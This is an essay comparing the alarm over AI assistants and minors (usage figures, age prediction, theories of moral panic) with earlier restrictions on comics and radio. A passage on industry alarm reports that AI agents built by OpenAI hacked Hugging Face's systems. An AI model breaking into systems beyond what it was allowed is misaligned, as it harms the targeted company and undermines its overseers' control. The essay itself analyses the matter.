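# How mass adoption changes what AI assistants may do, compared with earlier media panics

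## What a media panic is, and how AI assistants gained a mass audience

A moral panic is public alarm about a supposed threat to a society's values, where the alarm is out of proportion to the harm. Sociologists have used the term since the early 1970s for reactions to youth gangs, drugs and much else. A media panic is a moral panic about a new medium, and the usual worry is its effect on young people. Comic books, radio serials, television and video games are the standard twentieth-century examples.

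"Panic" describes the public's reaction and leaves open whether the harm is real. If a medium badly hurt a few hundred people while the public feared for millions, the alarm would be disproportionate even though the harm was real. Nobody can show that an alarm is disproportionate without first having some measure of the harm. People still dispute that measure for AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), so "alarm" is the safer word for now.

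A medium spreads beyond its first users, children take it up, alarm grows, and restrictions follow. This sequence was slow for social media. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 but didn't introduce special accounts for teenagers until 2024, as ABC News noted in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026). OpenAI introduced a teenage version of ChatGPT in August 2026, less than four years after the chatbot's launch. Some campaigners want rules to come even sooner. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics at the University of Chicago, told the reporters she hoped society would not "sleepwalk into this next tech revolution". The quicker response could mean that people learned something from social media, or that they now become alarmed on even less evidence.

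### The forms a restriction can take

A restriction is any rule that limits content, conduct or access. The most direct form is a ban. In 1955 Britain's Parliament made it a crime to print or sell horror comics likely to corrupt children. An industry code is a set of content rules that an industry writes and enforces itself, often to head off legislation, as American comics publishers did in 1954 with the Comics Code. An age rating labels content without changing it. The American games industry has put ratings such as "Mature" on its boxes since 1994, but it depends on shops and parents to keep those games from a twelve-year-old.

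The most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13 or older, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used one, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). It draws on a survey of 1,211 young people by the nonprofit Common Sense Media.

A changed default keeps the product open but gives some users a different version unless somebody switches it, as with the teenage version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users get this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's system estimates that they are under 18.

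### How a company sets what an assistant will do

Every buyer of a comic book gets the same content, and a censor can review it before it is printed. An AI assistant writes each answer when a user asks for it, so nobody can vet the answers in advance. The company has to shape the tendencies of the model, the trained program that produces the text.

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no particular standards for what to write, so at this stage it will continue a racist pamphlet as readily as a recipe. The company then trains it further on example conversations, and on scores that human raters or other models give to its answers, so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. An assistant picks up most of its habits of refusal at this second stage. It generalises from examples rather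 than following a list of forbidden topics, and it sometimes answers requests it should have declined or declines harmless ones, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Researchers call the second kind of mistake over-refusal.

Trainers need a description of how a model should behave, and several companies now publish one, generally called a model specification. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for Claude a constitution. Staff use the document to write training examples and grade answers, and a company may also train the model on the text itself. A model can still depart from its specification, so the published rules and the assistant's actual behavior are separate pieces of evidence.

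Two more layers act after training. The company, or another business that builds a product on the model, can place standing instructions ahead of every conversation, so the same model can serve as a homework tutor in one app and an AI companion (a chatbot for friendship, romance or role-play) in another. Filters are separate programs that block the user's message or the model's draft if it falls into a prohibited category. Instructions and filters are much quicker to change than a trained habit.

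The company can also treat users differently, most importantly by age. OpenAI began to roll out age prediction on 20 January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). The system uses behaviour and account data to estimate whether a user is under 18. If it estimates that they are, OpenAI limits content including graphic violence, risky viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Adults misclassified as minors can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking service. The estimate can change later, and OpenAI may then move an account from the adult version to the teenage one.

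Publishers and broadcasters could not adjust content to each person's age. A broadcaster could move a violent programme to a later hour, but a child and a parent watching together saw the same version. Social media companies could make that adjustment, and they introduced age checks and restricted versions for minors before AI companies did, as ABC News reported. An AI company can in principle protect minors with little effect on adults, but how well this works depends on how accurate its age estimates are and on how many of its users are minors and how many are adults.

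### From early adopters to a billion users

Before ChatGPT, most users of large language models were researchers and programmers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free website that anyone who could type could use. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, found that early adopters were disproportionately male, but that the gender gap had since narrowed a great deal and use was growing faster in lower-income countries.

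ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to a speech by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Willison (2025) covered in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. Much of that growth came in 2025. That August, Willison quoted the head of ChatGPT, who said it had 500 million weekly users at the end of March and expected it to reach 700 million that week. The figure was around 900 million by late February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). On 31 July, OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users, though CTV News noted that this total included the company's other products. A month later, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. At the end of September, Altman put the figure at 1.2 billion, as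 Rocha (2026) reported in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*.

These figures only approximate the number of people. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could be counted twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) adds that no reliable public estimate exists of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents. Still, more than one count in six would have to be a duplicate to bring ChatGPT below a billion people, and Gemini, Claude and other assistants have users too. A total for all assistants is harder to give because many people use several, but "more than a billion" seems a fair reading.

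How many of them are minors? The best available figure is 100 million under-18 users of ChatGPT a week. It surfaced when OpenAI shelved a planned erotic mode, and The Decoder, in *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, passed it on from the Financial Times, together with an error rate: the company's system had taken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. If that rate held across all of them, some 12 million young people a week would get the adult product. OpenAI could catch more of them by treating doubtful cases as minors, but adults would pay for it. With about 1.1 billion adult users, every percentage point of adults whom the system misjudges is another 11 million people with a teenager's assistant. (The two totals come from different months, so this is rough.)

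The United States has proper surveys, mostly of "chatbot" use, a term that covers both assistants and companions. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, a Pew Research Center report by Faverio and Sidoti (2025), found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. The Common Sense survey, which included younger children, found that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot. It also found that 47% of teenagers used AI at least weekly, and that 65% of children aged 9 to 17 had used it in their free time. In a separate Common Sense survey from March 2026, a similar share of that age group, 67%, had tried a chatbot, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026).

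A smaller share of adults than teenagers use chatbots at all. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 51% of American adults did not use them and 24% used them daily. Pew's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily use at 31% among people aged 18 to 29, 34% among those aged 30 to 49 and only 7% among those 65 and over. About three in ten teenagers use chatbots daily, so they are no heavier daily users than their parents' generation. A rule that makes an assistant tamer for everyone therefore affects a third of adults under 50 every day, whereas similar rules for a children's medium have little effect on adults.

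Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 57% of American teenagers had used chatbots to get information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun, in a survey run in September and October 2025. The uses that cause the most alarm were less common: 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

The second of these may be growing. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and asked whether they had ever sought a chatbot's advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these, 19.2% had, compared with 13.1% a year earlier, when the question was worded slightly differently. The 19.2% is probably higher than Pew's 12% partly because the survey included people aged 18 to 21, who had the highest rate,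 at 24.1%. It represents about 8 million young Americans. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents who had sought such advice had told nobody.

Despite the worry about AI, young people do not seem to like it very much. Only 11% of teenage users in the Common Sense survey said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. Supreet Mann, who directs research at Common Sense, suggests that children may treat AI as a tool, like a search engine, or that teenagers are ambivalent about using it. If children do treat it as a tool, then comics and video games, which they sought out for pleasure, are a poor comparison, and restricting AI may take away something children need for school.

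### Three questions, and the evidence for answering them

By late 2026 AI had gone through every step of the sequence, from mass audience to restrictions. The first question is whether its resemblance to earlier media panics goes beyond these steps, because similar steps can have different causes and outcomes. The second is which restrictions, past and present, the harm justified. Even when the harm is real, a restriction can be excessive if it doesn't reduce that harm or does more harm than it prevents. The third, a practical question for AI companies, is how to tell harm from panic while people are still alarmed and the long-term studies are unfinished.

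People on all sides of the debate about AI chatbots use the same kinds of evidence as in earlier media debates. The campaign against comics relied on a psychiatrist's case reports, which describe harm to one person or a few, with no comparison group. Debates about television and video games added surveys, cohort studies (which measure the same people repeatedly over time) and randomised experiments (which assign people to conditions by chance).

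For each kind of evidence, we can compare what people concluded from it at the time with what later work bore out, and see what kind of mistake it tended to produce. Usage logs are a partial exception, because comics publishers did not know what readers did with a comic after buying it, and television's audience meters recorded little more than which channel was on. For the other kinds, the record gives some idea of how far to trust such evidence about AI, which is why we examine the evidence by kind instead of by medium.

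## Theories of media panic, and how far they fit AI

Sociologists and psychologists have tried to explain why alarm about a new medium so often follows the same steps. They disagree about who starts the alarm, what keeps it going and when it ends, so their theories lead to different expectations about AI.

### How an alarm grows

The best-known account of how a moral panic develops is *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972). It draws on scuffles between two British youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside resorts in the 1960s, which one newspaper editor described as "without parallel in English history". In Cohen's account, an event or group comes to look like a threat to society's values, and the mass media portray it in a stereotyped way. Editors, bishops and politicians take a stand against it. Recognised experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities adopt new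 measures or, more often, fall back on old ones. The problem then fades from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Some panics lead to changes in the law, while others survive only in folklore.

In *Moral Panic Analysis*, a review of the field, Critcher (2008) explains how the threat grows. Reporters exaggerate what happened, predict worse to come and turn a word such as "Mod" into a symbol of danger. Police, courts and politicians become quicker to see further cases, and a local worry becomes a national one. Cohen also thought young people might start to live up to the label, so the reaction would produce more of the behaviour people feared. He found this hard to prove, and thirty years later called it the weakest link in his book.

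A later British panic about a medium, home video, followed the same sequence. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a two-year-old, James Bulger. The trial judge suspected that violent videos might be part of the explanation, and newspapers focused on *Child's Play 3*, a horror film that one boy's father had supposedly rented. *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos, and Scotland's largest video chain burnt its copies of the film. Four months later, as Cohen recounts, a senior police officer revealed that checks of the families' homes and rental records had found no sign that anyone had watched that film or anything like it.

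Many shocking events never set off a panic. Two months after the Bulger murder, white youths in London killed Stephen Lawrence, a Black 18-year-old. An official inquiry eventually blamed institutional racism in the police, but the public reaction never became a full panic. Cohen argues that a panic needs an enemy with little power to fight back, a victim the public identifies with, and general agreement that the problem goes beyond the single case. The police had plenty of power, and Cohen thought the wider public did not identify with young Black men from the inner city.

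By this standard, a teenager who confides in a chatbot is close to an ideal victim, since most parents can imagine their own child doing the same. The large AI companies are hard to cast as the enemy because they can afford lawyers, lobbyists and advertising. A small firm that makes an AI companion app is a much easier target.

### How to recognise disproportion

The American sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda put more weight on campaigners than on the media. Their 1994 book, which Critcher summarises, gives five criteria for a moral panic:

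- **Concern:** people worry more than before about the behaviour of some group, as polls, news coverage or lobbying can show.
- **Hostility:** they come to see that group as an enemy of respectable society.
- **Consensus:** a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- **Disproportion:** the concern is greater than the objective harm would justify.
- **Volatility:** the panic erupts suddenly and soon subsides.

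The whole concept depends on disproportion, which is also the hardest criterion to establish. Goode and Ben-Yehuda look for exaggerated or invented statistics, and for a refusal to admit that other activities do as much harm. American campaigners used such statistics in the 1980s when they claimed that 1.5 million children vanished or were abducted each year. The federal government set up a national register and then a national centre for missing children. From 1985 journalists began to attack the figures, and public attention declined, but the centre still exists.

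Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, used the alarm about LSD in the 1960s to add further clues that a reaction is disproportionate. People pass on atrocity stories that turn out to be false, treat rare outcomes as typical, use words such as "epidemic" and "plague", and propose laws that suspend ordinary constitutional rights. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD more dangerous than the Vietnam War. A year later *Science* published a report that the drug damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. A careful refutation in 1971 attracted far less attention.

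These clues are useful, but they mostly describe how people talk. People exaggerate real dangers too, so overheated language is only a reason to check a claim. Goode also compares LSD with alcohol, which harms unborn children and can cause delusions but provoked far less outrage in the sixties. The comparison shows that the public was inconsistent, but not which reaction was mistaken, because people may have worried too little about alcohol.

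### Why each new medium gets its turn

The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner applied the idea to media in a 1999 essay, *Dangerous Media?* According to The Philosophical Salon, an online magazine, she argues that people in a media panic see a new medium as a threat to their values, social cohesion or mental health. They blame it for problems with deeper causes, and those causes then get less attention.

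The magazine's essay applies this to a lawsuit in which two parents alleged that a chatbot had prompted their children to imagine and discuss killing them. It calls the reaction a textbook media panic and the children's attachment to the chatbot a symptom of existing vulnerabilities, which the chatbot could at most amplify. But it offers no evidence about this family, and amplifying a problem is a way of causing harm. If a chatbot pushed one lonely teenager in a thousand towards suicide and had no effect on anyone else, both the loneliness and the chatbot would be part of the explanation. The company could change the chatbot much more easily than anyone could cure the loneliness.

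Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, asked why these worries come back with every technology. The name refers to Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to push a boulder up a hill for ever. Her cycle has four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** A technology takes up more and more of children's time. Many people assume that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it, and they connect the newcomer with something that already worries them, such as teenage violence or depression.
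2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win attention by taking up the cause, but leave the search for answers to scientists, who gain funding and prestige.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** The scientists start more or less from scratch.
4. **No progress, and a new panic.** Results arrive too slowly to guide policy, and by then the technology is so much a part of daily life that changing it is difficult and expensive. A newer technology appears and everyone moves on.

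Orben argues that scientists start from scratch with each new technology because public worry brought their field into being and they have no agreed theory of how media affect people, which they could carry over from television to games and correct as they went. They therefore begin each time with the broadest possible question, whether the technology harms children in general. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham made a similarly sweeping case against comics in 1954, and other researchers have since made one against smartphones. Further work tends to show that effects vary with the child and the content, and that influence can run both ways, since a child's state of mind also affects what the child watches or plays. Before researchers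 can turn this into lasting knowledge, a new technology arrives and they return to the broad question. One researcher was already complaining in 1951 that the field kept going through the same stages.

Orben thinks somebody will eventually invent a harmful technology. She fears that if research continues in its present pattern, it will be too slow to detect the harm, so she proposes ways to get evidence sooner.

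### Objections to the idea of panic

Calling an alarm a panic can be a way to dismiss it before anyone has looked into the harm. Cohen denied that the term implies dismissal, and in the introduction to his book's third edition he worried as much about people ignoring real harm. For years, children in British care homes complained of serious abuse, and senior staff, officials and politicians disbelieved them or helped to cover it up. He also wished that campaigners could stir up something like a moral panic about massacres and torture, which the public found easy to ignore. Cohen's concept therefore allows for too little alarm as well as too much. People rarely use it that way in everyday argument, and the essay on the chatbot lawsuit is a fair example of the kind of dismissal the critics object to.

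Some sociologists object that the concept is close to useless, because nobody can measure the harm well enough to call a reaction disproportionate. Goode replied that these critics contradict themselves, because they say concern can't be compared with harm but also call the concern about LSD proportionate. He is right about those critics, but a more careful critic could make only the first claim, and his reply doesn't answer that. Cohen's reply is better. He imagines a country in which about 200 people a year make false asylum claims, and points out that a newspaper would plainly be exaggerating if it wrote of a flood of bogus refugees. His reply works wherever somebody has a count, but there usually isn't one in the early years of a new medium, when people most want to know whether to worry.

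Histories of panic also tend to collect the alarms that look foolish now. The people who warned about cigarettes and leaded petrol were right, and these histories leave them out. A list of mistaken alarms is therefore no basis for estimating how likely the next alarm is to be mistaken. Critcher found that even among the cases sociologists have chosen to study as panics, some problems were almost pure invention, others were minor but exaggerated, and a few were major but distorted by public debate. The history does show that intense, widely shared alarm is weak evidence of harm, because it has often occurred when there was little harm.

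The most useful way to tell a panic from reasonable concern is to count the harm using a source that doesn't depend on publicity, such as death records or a survey that puts the same questions to similar people every year. If reported cases climb with news coverage while the independent count stays flat, the coverage is probably producing the reports. If the count rises first, or rises most among the people who use the medium most, the concern has some basis, although heavy users may have been worse off to begin with. Another test is how people respond when a central claim turns out to be false. Reasonable people who had feared for 1.5 million missing children would have worried less on learning that the figure was wrong. In the case of LSD, people hardly noticed the correction.

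### Did the Netherlands panic about ChatGPT?

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) followed a possible panic from near its start, whereas most research on moral panics looks back at episodes that had already become notorious. They surveyed a panel of Dutch adults about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023, with 1,212 people in the first round and 750 in the last. They also collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT from 11 Dutch news outlets and used a language model to classify each sentence about it as negative, neutral or positive. They estimated how much of this coverage each person had seen by combining each outlet's coverage with people's reports of what they usually read.

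Neither coverage nor opinion turned more negative, as we would expect if a panic had been building. The share of respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88%, but news attention peaked and then declined. The overall tone of coverage stayed level, with negative sentences becoming less common and neutral ones more common. Opinion was slightly negative but far from panic in both the first and last rounds, when the average answer was 3.6 on a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better).

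People did learn from the news that ChatGPT existed. The researchers estimated that, among those who hadn't yet heard of it, 54% of people with high exposure to the coverage would learn of it by the next round, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. Exposure to more negative or more positive coverage had no detectable effect on what people thought of ChatGPT. This fits poorly with Cohen's theory, which gives the media a leading role in panics, though Dubèl and colleagues point out that they couldn't test the media's role in a panic that never happened.

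The average dipped to 3.3 in March and April, around the time of a widely reported open letter calling for a pause in AI development. A panic should be sudden and brief, so a trend across four rounds could easily miss one. But the dip was small, and it may only mean that people who had just heard of ChatGPT liked it less than the early enthusiasts did.

Dubèl and colleagues offer three explanations for the calm. ChatGPT may differ from earlier media because people expected it to affect skilled workers more than children. Journalists and governments may have become better at handling new technology. Or the panic may not have happened yet, because few children were using chatbots in 2023. Later events favour the third explanation. The respondents were all adults, with an average age of about 53, and the study ended long before large numbers of minors used AI. It is good evidence that a new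 technology doesn't cause a panic just by becoming well known, but it doesn't cover how the public reacted once children were involved.

### When the industry raises the alarm

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that AI has reversed the classic model of a panic. They write that campaigners in a classic panic are outsiders who condemn some marginal group, whereas the main people warning of catastrophe from AI are the chief executives, leading scientists and investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the villain is an imagined superhuman machine.

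They think that these warnings serve the companies in several ways. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is extremely powerful, which helps to attract investment. Fear of catastrophe can lead to licensing rules that large companies can afford and small rivals can't. This fear also draws attention away from current complaints about energy use, copying of creative work, and working conditions. The term "AI" helps because it is vague enough for people to discuss a chatbot and a hypothetical superintelligence as if they were the same thing.

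Goode and Ben-Yehuda had already considered a similar idea, that an elite engineers a panic to divert attention from its own failures, although they thought elites played only a marginal part in most panics. In their version the elite knows that it is exaggerating. Luccioni and LaCroix show that company leaders could gain from alarm, and they quote many alarming headlines, but they don't show that the leaders disbelieve their own warnings. They also don't measure how much of the alarm comes from companies. Their introduction mentions warnings from some of the field's most respected researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures, and many of these researchers and signatories have no AI product to sell.

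Luccioni and LaCroix also largely assume that fear of AI is disproportionate. But the feared catastrophe hasn't happened, so the dispute is about how likely it is, and a warning can be correct even if the people giving it profit from it. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Luccioni and LaCroix see this as an ordinary corporate security failure that talk of "rogue" AI helped to excuse. They are right that OpenAI was responsible for its agents, but the agents did break into another company's systems, so the fear of losing control of AI has some basis.

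The argument has much less force for the alarm about young users. Parents, doctors and campaigners are raising this alarm, as they did in earlier media panics, and they accuse the companies. No company becomes more valuable because parents think its chatbot is bad for their children. Luccioni and LaCroix suggest that fears about AI companions are often exaggerated, but they treat lawsuits over deaths that families blame on ChatGPT as a serious matter of corporate liability. "AI alarm" therefore covers at least two alarms, raised by different people, and either could be justified without the other.

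### What each theory predicts

Cohen, Goode and Ben-Yehuda, and Orben mainly explain how people react. Drotner comes closest to a prediction about the harm itself, because if people are blaming a medium for problems that predate it, removing the medium should change little. The table lists what each account would lead us to expect from AI and a finding that would count against it.

| Account | If it fits AI | What would count against it |
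|---|---|---|
| Cohen | A few shocking cases drive new rules, which fall hardest on small companion apps and on young users. | The strictest rules fall on the largest companies and follow a measured rise in harm. |
| Goode and Ben-Yehuda | The most alarming figures shrink when somebody checks them, and concern fades within a few years even if use keeps growing. | The figures hold up, and concern rises and falls with independent counts of harm. |
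| Drotner | Troubled teenagers who use chatbots fare no worse than equally troubled teenagers who don't. | Experiments that assign chatbot use by chance find that it makes some users worse off. |
| Orben | Early studies ask whether "AI" harms "teenagers", ignore work on older media and reach conflicting results. Restrictions come late or without good evidence. | Early studies separate kinds of use and user, and companies or legislators revise their rules in response. |
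| Luccioni and LaCroix | Company leaders stress distant catastrophe, play down harms for which courts could hold them liable, and favour rules that burden smaller rivals. | Leaders accept costly limits on their own companies, and experts with nothing to gain judge the danger to be just as great. |

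## The historical record: restrictions on comics, radio, television and games

Theories of media panic rely on the same few episodes, most of them American. Senate reports, trade papers and the codes themselves record who asked for each set of restrictions, what the rules were and who enforced them. These documents can also help test a common explanation, that a medium attracts restrictions when it reaches a wider and younger audience. If that is right, AI's billion users would be enough to explain the current wave of rules, regardless of what the assistants have done.

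### Comics

In the early 1950s, any child with ten cents could buy a comic book from any of roughly 100,000 newsdealers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) counted at least 150 titles in 1940, about 300 in 1950 and more than 650 in 1953. It put average monthly circulation at close to 17 million copies in 1940 and 68 million in 1953.

The circulation figures are less reliable than they look because many publishers didn't report their sales. The committee's staff assumed that publishers printed 300,000 copies of every issue and sold half of them, and that half the titles came out monthly and the rest every two months. For 150 titles this gives 16.9 million copies a month, which matches the figure for 1940. The fourfold rise in circulation is therefore mostly a rise in the number of titles. The same report puts sales in 1948 at about 50 million copies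 a month, from about 270 titles. If that is right, the number of titles more than doubled over the next five years while sales grew by only about a third. Comics already had an enormous readership before the alarm peaked.

The content of comics changed more than their readership did. Crime and horror titles were fairly few in 1948, but by spring 1954 publishers were printing over 30 million copies of them a month, about a fifth of all comics.

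Critics alleged that these comics were turning children into criminals, and the country was already worried about youth crime. The Senate had created its subcommittee on juvenile delinquency in April 1953, a year before the hearings on comics. According to DocsTeach's *Batman, No. 90* (1955), *Newsweek* reported in 1955 that the national crime rate had risen 33.4% since 1940, largely because of teenagers. By 1948 the best-known critic, Fredric Wertham, already wanted to keep comics from children under 16 (History Matters, *Good Shall Triumph over Evil*). He told the senators in 1954 that "Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry" (Library of Congress, 2022).

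The campaign against comics came in two waves. In 1948 the national association of prosecuting attorneys called for laws against selling objectionable comics to juveniles, and some towns passed them. Twelve of the larger publishers responded by adopting a six-point code, but they produced only a third of the country's comics. Dell, which published no crime comics, refused to join. Its vice-president, Helen Meyer, later testified that crime publishers would have used Dell "as an umbrella", because the same seal would have appeared on their comics and on Dell's. By 1950 the publishers' association had stopped reviewing comics, though its remaining members kept printing the seal on their covers.

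The subcommittee led the second wave with televised hearings in New York in April and June 1954. The senators said they were not proposing censorship, but they warned that "other ways and means" would be found if the industry failed to regulate itself. They also thought publishers should remove anything that might harm children, even before research had settled how much harm it did. That standard makes almost any restriction easy to justify, since nearly any story might harm some child.

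They did have reason to distrust some of the reassurance about comics. The Child Study Association of America, which advised parents on children's reading, had raised only mild objections to comics. It had accepted donations from a major comics publisher, which also paid the association's comics specialist as a consultant.

The publishers acted before the senators issued their report. According to *Operation Clean Up* (2013), the leading firms decided in August 1954 to hire a "czar" to censor their comics and to pay him $40,000 a year, which they hoped would put him beyond bribery. In September they announced the Comics Magazine Association of America, which had 17 member publishers and claimed to represent 90% of the industry's output. The association adopted its code on 26 October.

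The Comics Magazine Association of America's *The Comics Code of 1954* (1954) contains more than thirty rules on stories and artwork, and nine more on advertising. It required good to triumph over evil "in every instance" and banned the words "horror" and "terror" from magazine titles. Publishers could not show vampires, werewolves or the walking dead, or print the word "crime" much larger than the rest of a title. They had to treat police and judges with respect, keep slang to a minimum and use good grammar where they could.

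Several rules had little to do with delinquency. One of them, "Divorce shall not be treated humorously nor represented as desirable," was taken almost unchanged from the failed code of 1948. The publishers seem to have been responding to a general complaint about taste and morals as well as the fear of crime. They also held comics for adults to the same standard as comics for six-year-olds.

Charles Murphy, a former New York City magistrate, became the czar. The association planned for his staff to inspect every comic before it went to press, and approved comics carried a seal. No one was legally required to comply, but ComicsAlliance explains that the association worked closely with distributors to ensure that approved titles got preferential treatment. The senators' study of the trade shows why the distributors' support mattered so much. A newsdealer in a big city might stock 1,000 titles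 and had no time to read them. The country had about 1,350 wholesale outlets but only 13 national distributors, which paid publishers part of their income in advance. A publisher dropped by the distributors would have struggled to get its comics into shops.

The code lasted 57 years, with two main revisions. In 1971 the association allowed vampires and werewolves again if writers handled them in the tradition of *Dracula* and *Frankenstein*. That same year, Marvel published, without the seal, a Spider-Man story about drug abuse that the federal health department had suggested. The association then relaxed its rules on drugs too. In 1989 it replaced many specific bans with general principles, though it still promised "decent and wholesome comic books for children" in the new preamble (Comics Magazine Association of America, 1989). By then specialist comic shops would sell comics without a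 seal. Marvel left in 2001, and the last large publishers followed in 2011. As the association dissolved, it donated the rights to the seal to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, which defends comics against censorship, according to the fund's *The Comics Code*.

### Radio

Broadcasters had faced similar complaints twenty years earlier. Regular broadcasting began in the United States in 1920, and by 1938 radio had reached 82% of homes, according to *Radio Censorship* (Summers, 1939), a collection of articles and documents from the period. Surveys in Iowa and Kansas put children's exposure at 3.9 hours a day, or more than 1,400 hours a year, compared with 990 hours in a classroom. "Exposure" meant being at home while a radio was on, so children spent less time than this listening.

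Critics of radio in the 1930s usually complained about its effect on children's nerves. In 1933 a group of women graduates in Minneapolis and a parents' and teachers' organisation in Iowa condemned the "unnatural over-stimulation and thrill" of serials such as *Little Orphan Annie*, and the sponsors quickly toned them down. Time's *Mothers v. Curdlers* reported that a group of mothers in Scarsdale, New York, said current programmes "shatter nerves, stimulate emotions of horror, and teach bad grammar". The mothers and their children, aged 8 to 13, also rated the programmes and disagreed about nearly all of them. The mothers preferred news and history, while one child wrote, "I want a blood-curdling murder".

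Parents also objected to the advertising. Sponsors offered toy guns, badges and dolls in return for box tops, and in 1934 a member of the Child Study Association calculated that a mother who gave in every time would add at least $2 a week to her grocery bill. The association's chairwoman, Sidonie Gruenberg, complained that radio left parents more helpless than the comic strips did, because they couldn't lock it out of the house. In *Chills and thrills*, Dennis found from periodicals of the time that the controversy was one of the most publicised in radio's golden age.

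Mothers' groups complained, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had the power to act. In April 1935 its chairman, Anning Prall, warned stations about objectionable programmes, especially those for children. Abendpost's *Radio Programs* (1935), an editorial in a German-language newspaper, praised him for not seeking a new law, since the commission could already refuse to renew a station's licence.

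The network CBS published new rules in May. Writers of children's programmes could no longer present gangsters as heroes, make dishonesty appealing, encourage disrespect for parents or include anything that would "arouse harmful nervous reactions in the child". CBS also hired a child psychologist to form a committee to review scripts. NBC's 1938 rules restricted cliffhangers, barring any day's episode from ending in a way that left children in "undue morbid suspense" (Variety, 1938).

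The most concrete rules dealt with salesmanship. One set, which Variety (1939) printed that April, barred contests that sent children into strange places to ask strangers for box tops. Actors could not urge a child to buy the product while in character, or tell children that a purchase would keep the programme on the air. Anyone could check whether a sponsor had broken these rules, which was not true of a rule against morbid suspense.

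In July 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, adopted a code for its 425 member stations. Programmes for children had to reflect respect for parents, law and order, and "clean living". They could not include torture, horror or the supernatural, or anything else likely to overstimulate a child. Five months later the association held talks with outside groups. According to Variety (1939), one of the highlights was an admission that nobody knew nearly enough about which programmes harmed children. One child psychologist added that parents too often complained about what they disliked rather than about any effect they had observed.

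Broadcasters formally enforced these rules themselves. NBC required scripts 48 hours before a broadcast and could reject any of them. The Communications Act of 1934 forbade the FCC to censor programmes, but stations had to renew their licences with it every six months and show that they served the public interest. Summers notes that, officially, the commission had never refused a renewal because of objectionable programmes. Henry Bellows, a former member of the body that preceded the FCC, thought that regulators had refused just enough renewals to make the threat work. Each broadcaster, he wrote in 1935, "lives in abject fear of what the Commission may do".

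On Sunday 12 December 1937, NBC's broadcast of a family variety show included a comic sketch in which Mae West, a film star famous for innuendo, played Eve in the Garden of Eden. The FCC received 400 letters of protest, and NBC received over a thousand, along with about 450 that disagreed with the protesters. The sponsor apologised on air and the networks barred West from further programmes. The FCC's chairman, Frank McNinch, reprimanded NBC but took no formal action. According to a news report in Popik's *I feel like doin’ a Big Apple*, the FCC warned stations that it would reconsider the incident when their licences came up for renewal.

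About 200 more people wrote to the commission after the reprimand, and 125 of them criticised it for doing anything at all. Letters are a poor guide to public opinion in any case, because only people with strong feelings write them. In 1938 the commission held up the licences of several stations that had broadcast *Beyond the Horizon*, a Pulitzer Prize-winning play by Eugene O'Neill with words such as "hell" and "damnation" in it. It had received exactly one letter of complaint. Newspapers objected to the threat of censorship, and the commission backed down. (Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds*, the most famous radio scare of all, came a few weeks later.)

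The broadcasters' association revised its radio code many times and kept it until the early 1980s.

### Television

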